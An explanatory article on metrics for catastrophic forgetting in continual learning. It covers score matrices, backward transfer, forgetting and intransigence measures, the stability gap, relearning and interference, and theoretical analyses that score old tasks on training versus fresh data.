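# How catastrophic forgetting is measured: error on seen and unseen tasks in sequential learning

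## Learning tasks in sequence and recording the scores

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of a neural network's earlier abilities when it learns something new. Older papers also call it catastrophic interference. A neural network computes its answers using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes in small steps to make the answers more accurate. In most networks, everything the network can do depends on the same weights, so a change that helps with new material can make the answers to old material worse. Nothing in ordinary training prevents this. Researchers agree that it happens, but how much a particular model forgets is harder to say because the figure depends on the method of measurement.

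A task is a distribution of data, consisting of inputs and their correct answers (the targets), which the model learns during one stretch of training and which has its own test set. Telling cats from dogs in photographs is a task. In sequential training, the model learns T tasks in order, starting each new task with the weights left by the previous one, normally without access to the data of earlier tasks. Researchers used to train networks generally on constant or uniformly sampled data, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* recounts, so every kind of example kept coming back. In a task sequence, the old examples do not come back, and training reduces the error on the current task only. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the result as movement through the space of possible weights. Learning the first material brings the network to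 a point that works for it. Learning the next material moves the network to another point, and forgetting is catastrophic when that new point is useless for the first material.

Training error is the average error on the n examples that the model learned from. Generalization error is the expected error on fresh examples from the task's distribution D. For a model f and a loss ℓ that scores each answer, they are

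$$\text{training error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_k),y_k), \qquad \text{generalization error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, error is the share of answers that are wrong and accuracy is the share that are right. Researchers can't compute the expectation over D exactly for real data, so they estimate it on a test set kept out of training. A model that memorizes its training examples can have zero training error and still have a high generalization error.

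### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add using backpropagation, the standard procedure, which uses the error at the output to calculate a correction for every weight. The network first learned the 17 "ones" sums (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained on the 17 "twos" sums. According to French, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos, to 1% five trials later, and to zero by the fifteenth trial. Two of the sums, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belong to both lists, so the zero, taken literally, includes problems the network was still practicing.

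McCloskey and Cohen also repeated, with a neural network, a human memory experiment that Barnes and Underwood had published in 1959. *APECS* (McLaren, 1993) describes both versions. People learned eight pairs of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", until they made no mistakes. They then learned a second list with the same syllables and new adjectives ("dax" with "keen") until they had more than 90% right. Afterward they could recall about half of the first list's adjectives, and control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain the drop. In the network's version, one input stood for the syllable and another for the list, so the network received different inputs for "dax" in the first list and "dax" in the second. Even minimal training on the second list wiped out nearly all of the first. When training alternated between the lists, the network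 reached 100% on both, which showed that it had room for all the pairs and that the forgetting came from the order of training.

Scoring a network requires a rule for what counts as correct, because its output is a row of activation values that never exactly matches the target. Accounts differ on the rule used in 1989. McLaren says McCloskey and Cohen required every output unit to come within 0.1 of its target, while French gives the margin as 0.5 for both of the early studies. With a target of 1, an output of 0.7 passes at 0.5 and fails at 0.1, so under the stricter rule a score can collapse even though the output has moved only a little. McLaren's own simulation is evidence against explaining the collapse this way. The network, trained on a two-item version of the word lists with slightly modified backpropagation, failed on the first list even under a "best match" rule, which counts an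 output as correct if it is closer to the right response than to any other response in the lists.

In the other founding study, *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), the psychologist Roger Ratcliff trained encoder networks on items one after another, as a person studies them in a memory experiment. Encoder networks learn to reproduce each input pattern at their output. The networks rapidly forgot items they had learned well. Ratcliff also tested how well they could tell studied items from new ones, and found that with more learning this ability either declined or rose and fell irregularly.

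That comparison between scores on seen and unseen material can change the conclusion. In *Episodic Memory in Connectionist Networks*, Kortge (1990) tested a new learning rule that changes weights mainly in response to the unfamiliar parts of an input. Kortge gave encoder networks 15 of 16 random patterns, each in a single presentation of up to 1,000 learning steps, then measured how closely output matched input for all 16. In further runs with patterns that resembled one another, larger networks under this rule matched the studied patterns about as well as smaller ones did, but matched unstudied patterns much less closely. Size made no difference to memory when measured on the studied patterns alone, but the larger networks forgot less when memory was measured as the difference between the scores on studied and unstudied patterns.

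Kortge also found much less forgetting under plain backpropagation than Ratcliff had. This was probably because Ratcliff's units had activations between 0 and 1, which makes the internal patterns for different items more alike, and because his network started with smaller weights. Percentages from this period therefore describe particular small networks and may not hold for others.

In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg borrowed another way of scoring from the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, measuring how long a network took to relearn the old material. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often recovered it very quickly, though French notes that later work found deeper forgetting. Retention (the score on the old task after learning the new one) and relearning speed can rank methods differently. In *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, Ashley,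 Ghiassian and Sutton (2021) trained small networks on two classes of handwritten digits, then on two others, then on each pair again in the same order, moving on each time once running accuracy had held at 90% for five steps. They compared four optimizers, the procedures that turn errors into weight changes. Networks trained with RMSProp had by far the best retention, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the oldest and simplest of the four, scored best on relearning. When pictures of clothing replaced the digits, retention was below 0.1% for every optimizer, and only relearning could distinguish them.

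### Task identity and new classes

A retention score near zero is surprising because guessing between two classes gives 50%. The form of the test probably explains much of the difference. Ashley and colleagues used a single four-class problem, so a network that has come to answer only with the two newest classes gets every old picture wrong. If the network's choice had been limited to the two old classes, it would have scored about 50% even if it could no longer tell them apart at all.

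To interpret the scores, one has to know whether the model receives the identity of the task at test time and whether later tasks bring new classes. McCloskey and Cohen's word-list network received the identity through the input that stood for the list. Newer models commonly receive it through a multi-headed network, in which each task has its own output layer, or head, and the tester selects the right one. *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks* describes this as the typical design for models that perform several tasks. Researchers call the setting task-incremental when the model gets the task identity, and domain-incremental when it does not but the possible answers stay the same throughout. In class-incremental learning, new classes keep arriving and the model has to choose among all of them, which usually produces the worst forgetting of the three.

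### The score matrix

In every setting, researchers measure forgetting from a table of scores. They test the untrained model on every task and record the scores as row 0. They then train it on task 1, test it on every task again, and record row 1. They repeat this for each later task. After T tasks, the table has T + 1 rows and T columns, and the entry $a_{i,j}$ in row i and column j is the score on task j after training on task i.

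In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) filled in such a matrix for three language models of about a billion parameters or fewer. They credit the layout to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017). Each model learned to classify central-bank statements, then to answer school science questions, then to solve arithmetic problems, with 500 training examples per task. Row 0 holds the scores of the model as its developer released it, so "untrained" means only that it has not yet been trained on the sequence. The researchers tested each model before the first stage and after every stage on all three tasks, including those it had not yet trained on, which gave twelve scores per model. They kept the test examples out of training.

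The matrix below shows invented figures for four tasks. Each entry is the percent accuracy on fresh test examples. Every task is a choice between two answers, so guessing scores 50. The diagonal is in bold.

| Row | Latest training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | task 1 | **90** | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| 2 | task 2 | 80 | **92** | 65 | 52 |
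| 3 | task 3 | 93 | 78 | **90** | 58 |
| 4 | task 4 | 70 | 74 | 82 | **94** |

The diagonal entries, where i equals j, are the scores on tasks the model has just learned. The 92 in row 2 is the accuracy on task 2 right after training on it. Low scores here would suggest poor learning rather than forgetting.

The scores below the diagonal are for tasks the model learned earlier. In the column for task 1, accuracy starts at 90, falls to 80 after the model learns task 2, rises to 93 after task 3, and drops to 70 after task 4. The model saw no further examples of task 1, so later training can evidently improve accuracy on an old task as well as reduce it. Accuracy on task 2 only falls, from 92 to 78 after task 3 and then to 74 after task 4.

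The entries above the diagonal and all of row 0 are scores on tasks the model has not yet seen. After training on task 1 alone, the model scores 60 on task 2, ten points better than guessing, so something it learned from task 1 carries over. Training on task 1 does not improve its score on task 4, and that score is only 58 just before training on task 4 begins. Researchers who test only on tasks the model has already learned leave these entries blank, and they cannot fill them in later unless they saved the model at each stage.

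The matrix has no column for abilities outside the sequence. Paula and colleagues therefore kept a reference set that belonged to none of the tasks, and they report cases in which a model changed in harmful ways that could not be seen from the task scores alone.

### Four decisions behind any single number

Researchers rarely publish only the matrix. Comparing two training methods requires a single number for each, and reducing the matrix to that number takes four decisions.

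The amount of forgetting measured depends on which earlier score is used as the reference. In the example, task 1 ends at 70. That is a loss of 20 points from its score of 90 just after the model learned it, a loss of 23 from its best score of 93, and a gain of 20 over the untrained model's score of 50. Backward transfer, a standard measure, uses the score from just after each task was learned. Researchers can also report the final score of 70 without a reference.

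The scores also depend on which examples are used for testing. In the addition experiment, the test sums were the same as the training sums, so the fall from 100% to zero is a change in training error. The example matrix holds scores on fresh examples. Testing each task on its own training examples during the same four-task run would produce a second matrix, which might show a different amount of forgetting on task 1.

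Then there is the set of tasks that enters the average, which may be only those learned so far or all T of them.

Finally, the scores depend on when the network is tested. While McCloskey and Cohen's network was training on the twos, it got 20% of its old sums right at one point, 1% five trials later and none soon after that. Most later studies test only once per task, at the end of its training, and many report only the final row of scores. In the example, performance on task 1 is better after task 3 than ever before, but after task 4 it is the lowest since training began, so the final row depends on which task researchers stop after.

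## Forgetting as a drop from an earlier score

The last row of the score matrix holds the finished model's score on every task. The mean of that row is the final average accuracy:

$$\text{final average}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}a_{T,j}.$$

In the example matrix, the final average is (70 + 74 + 82 + 94)/4 = 80. A model that scored 80 on each task right after learning it, and then lost nothing, would have the same average.

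To separate such cases, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, added measures of transfer between tasks. Their backward transfer (BWT) compares the final score on each task with the score right after the model learned it, and averages the differences over every task except the last, which no further training follows:

$$\text{BWT}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right).$$

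In the example, the differences are −20, −18 and −8, so backward transfer is −15.3. A negative value means the model got worse at its old tasks.

Backward transfer and the final average are linked through the diagonal of the matrix. The mean of the diagonal entries is the learning accuracy, which *Continual Normalization* (2022) reports to show how well a model picks up new tasks. Each final score is a diagonal score plus the change since then, so

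$$\text{final average}=\text{learning accuracy}+\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}.$$

For the example, 91.5 − 11.5 = 80.

This identity helps explain a result from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, who trained a plain network on 20 tasks, each made of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. With one pass over each task's data, backward transfer was −0.08 and the final average was 0.53. With five passes, backward transfer was −0.40, but the final average fell only to 0.43. The identity implies that learning accuracy rose from about 0.61 to 0.81, so the network forgot more with five passes partly because it had first learned the tasks better.

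### The best past score as the reference

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that backward transfer ignores everything between the diagonal score and the final one. In their example, accuracy on a task starts at 0.7, then goes to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as the model learns three more tasks. The loss is 0.2 from the starting score but 0.3 from the best one. They therefore measure forgetting from the best score in any row before the last:

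$$F=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{1\le i\le T-1}a_{i,j}-a_{T,j}\right).$$

Here a positive value means that the model got worse. In the example matrix the losses are 93 − 70 = 23, 92 − 74 = 18 and 90 − 82 = 8, which average to F = 16.3. Backward transfer gives a loss of 15.3, one point less, because it uses task 1's diagonal score of 90 instead of its peak of 93 in row 3, and this three-point difference is averaged over three tasks.

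F is always at least as large as minus the backward transfer. For every task except the last, the formula takes the maximum over a set of scores that includes the diagonal score, so the drop from that maximum is at least as large as the drop from the diagonal score. The two figures are equal when every old task had its best earlier score on the diagonal.

F can still be negative, because a model may finish with a higher score on an old task than it ever had before, so Chaudhry and colleagues give the range for a single task as −1 to 1. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the final row out of the maximum, but states that the drop cannot be below zero. That would be true only if the maximum included the final row.

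Measuring the drop from the best earlier score can overstate forgetting. Accuracy fluctuates a little from row to row by chance, and the highest of ten such scores is probably a lucky one. A model whose accuracy only fluctuated would tend to have positive F, especially in a long sequence, while its backward transfer would be close to zero on average.

### Low forgetting with little learning

If training never changed the weights, every column of the matrix would be constant. Backward transfer and F would both be zero, and the final average in the example would be 50, no better than guessing.

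Some real methods have a milder form of this problem. *Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Hu and Zhou, 2026) compares ways of teaching six tasks in sequence to a model that takes images and text. The average drop on earlier tasks over the course of training was only 0.06 points with a method called ModalPrompt, against 6.81 with one called SEFE. But the final average score was 52.5 with ModalPrompt and 66.5 with SEFE. The paper's own method, DRAPE, lost 0.04 points and finished at 69.4, so a method can forget little and still learn well.

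Protecting old tasks can nevertheless make a model learn new ones less well. DRAPE restricts updates to a part of the model that all tasks share. On a second benchmark, with eight tasks, removing this restriction raised learning accuracy from 68.1 to 69.0 but lowered the final average from 67.5 to 64.9.

Chaudhry and colleagues introduced a separate measure for the failure to learn, which they call intransigence. They train a reference model on the data of tasks 1 to k together and record its score on task k, written $a^*_k$. Intransigence is the gap between that score and the sequential model's score right after learning the task:

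$$I_k=a^*_k-a_{k,k}.$$

The experiments used the class-incremental setting, with handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. One method was a version of elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. In some runs, the network could also train on ten stored images of each earlier digit.

| Training method | Final average (%) | Forgetting | Intransigence on the last task |
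|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.0 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| EWC | 55.8 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Plain training with stored images | 73.7 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| EWC with stored images | 79.7 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EWC without stored images had the least forgetting of the four, but its accuracy on the last two digits was 77 points below the reference model's. Adding the stored images nearly doubled its forgetting but raised its final average by 24 points.

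Intransigence can also be misleading. When the same researchers used 100 classes of photographs, plain training with stored images had an intransigence of −0.30, so it beat the reference model on the newest classes, but its final average was 12.9% and its forgetting was 0.64. Chaudhry and colleagues interpret negative values as a benefit from earlier learning, but here the network had probably come to answer mostly with its newest classes, which raises the score on those classes and lowers it on the rest.

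### Scores relative to joint training

In joint training, a model learns from the data of all tasks mixed together. Its score is an estimate of what the network could achieve if the data did not arrive in sequence. Kemker, McClure and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, built three measures around this comparison:

$$\Omega_{\text{base}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{a_{i,1}}{a_{\text{ideal}}},\qquad \Omega_{\text{new}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}a_{i,i},\qquad \Omega_{\text{all}}=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{a_{\text{all},i}}{a_{\text{ideal}}}.$$

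Here $a_{\text{ideal}}$ is the jointly trained network's accuracy on the first task, and $a_{\text{all},i}$ is the sequential model's accuracy, after task $i$, on test data from everything it has learned so far. The first measure shows how well the model retains the first task, the second shows how well it learns new tasks, and the third combines the two.

These measures are averages over the whole sequence, so an early loss that persists lowers them more than a late one. Suppose a jointly trained model scored 95 on task 1 of the example. The sequential model's scores on that task in rows 2 to 4 are 80, 93 and 70, which average 81, so $\Omega_{\text{base}}$ is 81/95, or 0.85. The final score alone would give 70/95, or 0.74.

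Kemker and colleagues also found a model that retained earlier learning well but learned little that was new. In their test with handwritten digits, each task shuffled the pixels differently. GeppNet, a network that stores its training data and replays it, scored 0.91 for retention of the first task but only 0.24 for new tasks. A plain network scored 0.43 for retention and 1.00 for new tasks, and its combined score was much higher than GeppNet's, at 0.70 against 0.36.

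Dividing every score by accuracy on the first task is questionable when later tasks are harder or easier than the first. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* (2021) instead divides the sequential model's average at each stage by the jointly trained model's average at the same stage. Both averages cover all tasks, including those not yet learned.

A ratio is also uninformative if the reference model has learned nothing. In *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019), two networks appeared to improve on $\Omega_{\text{all}}$ for one set of images because the reference accuracy was no better than chance, and a small random fluctuation was enough to exceed it. Kemker's ratios and Chaudhry's forgetting are still used. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists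 them among the measures for language models.

### Points lost on different scales

Averaging raw drops treats a point on one task as equal to a point on any other. In the example, task 1 fell from 90 to 70. Guessing scores 50, so the model lost half of its 40-point advantage over guessing. On a task with 100 equally common classes, where guessing scores 1, the same fall would remove less than a quarter of the advantage. Dividing by a joint-training score does not solve this, because a model that only guesses between two answers would still get 0.53 if the joint-training score were 95.

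The unit can matter even more for language models. Researchers often score them by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), where lower is better. A rise from 10 to 20 and a rise from 100 to 110 are the same size in perplexity, but the loss per token grows by 0.69 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. If forgetting is an average of perplexity differences, the tasks with the highest perplexity can dominate it. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) reports cumulative forgetting in perplexity in its main comparison of models, but the mechanism that decides how much old text to replay during training tracks forgetting in the logarithm of perplexity.

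Different measures of the same output can also rank methods differently. In *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reconstruct brain scans from four clinical domains in turn, ending with tumors. They then measured reconstruction accuracy on the first three domains, using a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. EWC scored 10.1, 8.3 and 13.2, while the researchers' own method, which freezes the parts of the model most important to earlier domains, scored 25.6, 18.5 and 19.3. But EWC had the higher final average on an index of structural similarity, 0.835 against 0.810. The researchers suggest that EWC did better on this index because the model was trained directly on it and EWC left the model freer to optimize it.

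### Different formulas under the same name

Papers published in 2026 can give different values for "backward transfer" even with the same matrix and the same unit. Hu and Zhou subtract the later score from the earlier one, so a positive value means forgetting. They also calculate the average loss after each stage and then average over the stages. In the example matrix, the average losses are 10 after task 2, 5.5 after task 3 and 15.3 after task 4, and the mean of these is 10.3.

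In *FreeMOCA*, a study of malware classifiers, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2026) keep the original sign but average the differences over every combination of an old task and a later stage. The example has six such combinations, with differences of −10, +3, −14, −20, −18 and −8, which average −11.2. They define forgetting as the absolute value of this average when it is negative, and as zero otherwise.

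| Measure as named in the paper | Paper | Value for the example matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer | Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −15.3 |
| Backward transfer | Asadi and colleagues | −11.2 |
| Backward transfer | Hu and Zhou | 10.3 |
| Forgetting | Chaudhry and colleagues | 16.3 |
| Forgetting | Asadi and colleagues | 11.2 |

Replacing negative forgetting with zero, or clipping it, hides improvement. On Android malware, Asadi and colleagues' method, FreeMOCA, had a backward transfer of +0.148, so it got considerably better at old tasks. Its forgetting is 0, the same as for a method whose scores on old tasks didn't change. The researchers report the improvement in a separate column. The result also depends on whether clipping comes before or after averaging. If one task gains 10 points and another loses 10, clipping the average gives zero forgetting, while clipping each task first gives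 an average of 5 points.

The reported forgetting figures are also inconsistent: FreeMOCA's follow the stated formula, but those for the nine other methods do not. For instance, LwF has a backward transfer of −0.169 on Windows malware, so its forgetting should be 0.169, but the reported value is 0.096. The figures for these nine methods apparently come from a different calculation. FreeMOCA is well ahead on Windows malware by either calculation, with forgetting of 0.006, but the order of the other methods changes. iCaRL ranks second by backward transfer and fourth by reported forgetting.

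Reporting both the drop from the diagonal and the drop from the best score can be informative if the formulas are clear. In one setting, Mamalakis and colleagues' method had forgetting of 0.87 decibels but backward transfer of only −0.14. The model may have improved on some old domains after learning them and then lost the gain. Alternatively, gains on some domains may have offset losses on others in the backward transfer but not in their forgetting measure, which cannot go below zero and so counts only losses. The full matrix would be needed to tell which happened.

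### Drops between the end-of-task tests

All the formulas so far use scores from the end of each task, so they miss any changes in between. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested models during training on seven benchmarks. Even with leading methods for preventing forgetting, accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply when a new task began, and often recovered later. The researchers call this the stability gap. It was larger when successive tasks were less alike.

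The formula for EWC suggests why protection fails at first. During a new task, EWC adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^*\right)^2.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value at the end of the earlier task, $F_i$ is its estimated importance, and λ sets the overall strength. The pull on each weight is the penalty's derivative, $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$. When training switches to the new task, every weight equals its old value, so the pull is zero and the first step is the same as in plain training. Replaying stored examples has a similar weakness, because a model that has just learned those examples well has little error on them to correct.

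*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* also splits the updates into a part that learns the new task and a part that protects the old ones. The findings were consistent for replay and for penalties on weight changes, but left open questions about methods that use stored examples as constraints.

The gap matters most when people use a model while it is still training. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had already noted that researchers can add rows to the matrix by testing more often, even after every example, so that each column becomes a learning curve. But extra rows can only raise the best past score in F, never lower it, so a temporary collapse leaves F unchanged. Detecting one requires the lowest score during training, and *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* proposes measures of worst-case performance to do this.

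Another option is to average accuracy over all of training. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this in *Brain-inspired hierarchical modularity for general continual learning*, for data streams in which old and new classes overlap. On a set of bird photographs, their method beat the strongest alternative by 12.6% on this average and by 24.6% on accuracy at the end of training. The average includes any collapse in accuracy during training, but a short collapse barely changes it.

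### Relearning, interference and probes

A low score on an old task shows that the model no longer gives the right answers, but not whether the knowledge behind them is gone. Relearning speed is one way to find out. Ashley and colleagues calculated it from how many steps a network needed to master a task the first time and the second time. Their best optimizer by this measure was not the best by retention.

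A relearning speedup doesn't show how many steps the network saved. A network that learns a task in 400 steps and relearns it in 100 has the same fourfold speedup as one that takes 40 steps and then 10. Relearning may also be faster because the task in between taught the network something useful for both tasks. A control network trained only on the intervening task before starting the old one would separate this benefit from memory.

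Ashley and colleagues compared two further measures, which apply to pairs of examples and do not require a sequence of tasks. Activation overlap is the average product of the network's internal activations for two inputs. It rests on French's argument from 1991 that networks forget because they use the same units for different things. Pairwise interference is the change in error on example a after one training step on example b:

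$$PI=J(\theta_{t+1};a)-J(\theta_t;a),$$

where J is the error and θ stands for all the weights. A positive value means that learning b made the network worse at a. For a small step of size η under plain gradient descent, the change is approximately

$$PI\approx-\eta\,\nabla J(\theta_t;a)\cdot\nabla J(\theta_t;b),$$

so interference occurs when the two examples pull the weights in opposing directions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's training method is based on the same product. It compares each proposed update with the gradients on stored examples and alters the update if it would increase the error on an old task.

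The interference on example a, summed over every step of later training, equals the total rise in error on a, so pairwise interference breaks forgetting down into single steps. In practice, researchers average it over a fixed selection of pairs, which may not match the examples the network trains on. This average can therefore rank methods differently from retention.

These measures are useful where there are no separate tasks to master. Ashley and colleagues applied them to two standard control problems, in which a network learned to predict future reward while an agent acted according to fixed rules. The optimizers' rankings varied widely across the four measures, although plain gradient descent often forgot less than Adam, a popular newer optimizer. The researchers recommend reporting both retention and relearning for task sequences, and at least pairwise interference for forgetting within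 a single control problem. They advise against relying on activation overlap alone.

A probe tests the network's internal features. Researchers freeze the network after the last task, train a new output layer on data from an old task, and measure its accuracy on fresh examples from that task. If the probe does well where the network fails, the features have survived and the problem is how the network turns them into answers. Because the probe is trained on old data, its score measures what can be recovered from the network, which may be much more than the network can do unaided. Even random features can support a fairly good probe, so researchers need to run the same test on the untrained network for comparison.

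Chaudhry and colleagues' results with digits suggest that measured forgetting can depend heavily on whether the tester supplies the task. After plain training, forgetting was 0.62 when the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen, but 0.12 when the tester supplied the task and it only had to choose between two. Much of the apparent loss was therefore probably confusion between digits from different tasks, and the network could still tell most of the original pairs apart.

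## Old tasks scored on training data or on fresh data

Experimenters usually fill the score matrix with results on fresh examples. In theoretical work, researchers often score old tasks on the very examples the model trained on. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, define forgetting after k tasks as the current model's average loss on the training data of the tasks so far:

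$$F(k)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\left\|X_t w_k-y_t\right\|^2.$$

The rows of $X_t$ are the training inputs of task t, $y_t$ holds their targets, and $w_k$ holds the model's weights after task k. The model is linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the input's components. The formula contains no earlier score.

### When the current loss is the forgetting

Evron and colleagues don't need to subtract the loss measured just after the model learned a task, because it would always be zero. They assume that the tasks are jointly realizable, meaning that one setting of the weights solves them all without error. The model is also overparameterized, with more weights than a task has independent training examples, so many solutions fit each task exactly. Gradient descent, run to convergence, reaches the exact solution closest to its starting weights. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From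 Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, write out the subtraction as the loss on each task now minus the loss just after the model learned it, and mark the second term as zero. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) uses the same argument for a wider class of models, which includes some linear classifiers.

A squared loss can't go below zero, and here every old task starts at zero, so this measure of forgetting can never be negative.

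Forgetting no longer equals the current training loss if training stops early or the data contain contradictions. If the training loss on a task is 0.05 when the model has just learned it and 0.15 later, forgetting is 0.10 but the current loss is 0.15. The average also includes the latest task, whose loss is zero, so with two tasks, a loss of 0.4 on the first gives forgetting of 0.2. Averaging over earlier tasks alone would give 0.4.

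For example, a model with two weights starts at (0, 0). Task 1 has one training example, with input (1, 0) and target 1, and training moves the weights to the nearest exact solution, (1, 0). Task 2 also has one example, with input (0.6, 0.8) and target 1.4. The model's output for it is 0.6, which is 0.8 too low, and the smallest correction moves the weights to (1.48, 0.64). The model now outputs 1.48 instead of 1 for task 1's example, so the training loss on task 1 has risen from 0 to 0.48², or about 0.23.

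### Improvement on old tasks

Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, object that a measure based on training loss doesn't reflect how well the model generalizes on old tasks. It also differs from what experimenters measure, and it can't show an improvement on old tasks because it can't be negative. They instead define forgetting as the average change in generalization error.

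The two-weight model supports the objection. Suppose that the correct weights for both tasks are (1, 1), which fit both examples, and that the two components of a fresh input are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected squared error on fresh inputs is then the squared distance between the model's weights and (1, 1). This error falls from 1 after task 1 to 0.36 after task 2, even though the error on the one training example from task 1 rises.

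More generally, Evron and colleagues show that fitting a new task never moves the weights farther from a joint solution. If that solution is also correct for fresh data, and fresh inputs vary equally in all directions as in the example, generalization error on old tasks cannot rise, so the two measures can never both be positive. But if every fresh input for task 1 were (1, 0), the error on fresh data would rise exactly as the training loss does.

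Lin and colleagues derive an exact formula that agrees with this. When two tasks have the same correct weights and no noise, and a model with 100 weights trains on 50 examples per task, its expected error falls to half its starting value after the first task and to a quarter after the second, so forgetting is negative.

The advantage of the training loss is that it allows guarantees for any data. Lin and colleagues assume that input components are drawn independently from a normal distribution. Evron and colleagues note that work allowing noisy targets has needed such restrictions on the inputs, while their own analysis covers any data matrices. In exchange, they assume joint realizability, partly because it excludes tasks that contradict each other, where forgetting the old one could be beneficial.

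The guarantees concern the worst case over all jointly realizable tasks, with the data and the joint solution scaled so that forgetting is at most 1. Evron and colleagues found no useful guarantee for tasks seen only once, because worst-case forgetting approaches 1 in long sequences. When two tasks alternate, worst-case forgetting is about 0.02 after ten rounds of fitting. When T tasks repeat in a cycle, it is at most $T^2/\sqrt{k}$ after k rounds, provided that k is greater than $T^2$. This bound can be weak in practice, since with three tasks it takes 8,100 rounds to fall to 0.1. Random orders also have guarantees.

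No such guarantee exists for the distance to the joint solution. When two tasks are nearly alike, each fit barely moves the weights, so the weights can stay far from the joint solution for arbitrarily many fits even though the error on both training sets is small. In the two-weight model, that distance determined the generalization error, so a worst-case guarantee on training loss doesn't carry over to fresh data.

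It also leaves out the amount of data. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar, 2025) points out that analyses that hold for every data distribution can't show how forgetting depends on the number of examples.

### Splitting the change on fresh data into three parts

An identity connects the two measures. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, start from the rise in expected error on fresh data, which they call population forgetting. It is backward transfer with the sign reversed, measured in loss and averaged over possible training sets and training runs. Write $R_{D_i}$ for the generalization error on task i and $R_{S_i}$ for the training error. Adding and subtracting the training errors gives, for one old task,

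$$R_{D_i}(w_T)-R_{D_i}(w_i)=\underbrace{R_{D_i}(w_T)-R_{S_i}(w_T)}_{\text{cross-task gap}}+\underbrace{R_{S_i}(w_T)-R_{S_i}(w_i)}_{\text{empirical forgetting}}+\underbrace{R_{S_i}(w_i)-R_{D_i}(w_i)}_{\text{intra-task gap}}.$$

The cross-task gap is fresh error minus training error at the end of the sequence. Empirical forgetting, which Evron and colleagues study, is the rise in training error. The intra-task gap is training error minus fresh error just after the model learned the task, so it is normally negative.

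Suppose test error on an old task rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and training error rises from 0 to 0.15. The cross-task gap is 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.15, empirical forgetting is 0.15 − 0 = 0.15, and the intra-task gap is 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. Population forgetting is their sum, 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.20.

| Case | Training error | Error on fresh data | Cross-task gap | Empirical forgetting | Intra-task gap | Population forgetting |
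|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0 → 0.15 | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| Only memorization lost | 0 → 0.10 | 0.10 → 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Two-weight model | 0 → 0.23 | 1.00 → 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.23 | −1.00 | −0.64 |

In the middle row, the model has lost its advantage on the examples it memorized but is no worse at the task. Someone who tested it only on training data would report forgetting of 0.10.

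Taheri and colleagues had earlier used the same split, but when training error starts at zero they drop the intra-task gap, which can't be positive in that case. This leaves an upper bound on population forgetting. With zero initial training error, the two remaining terms always add up to the final error on fresh data, which is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 in the first row. The bound is therefore never negative and, like the training loss, can't show improvement.

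### Stability under the replacement of one example

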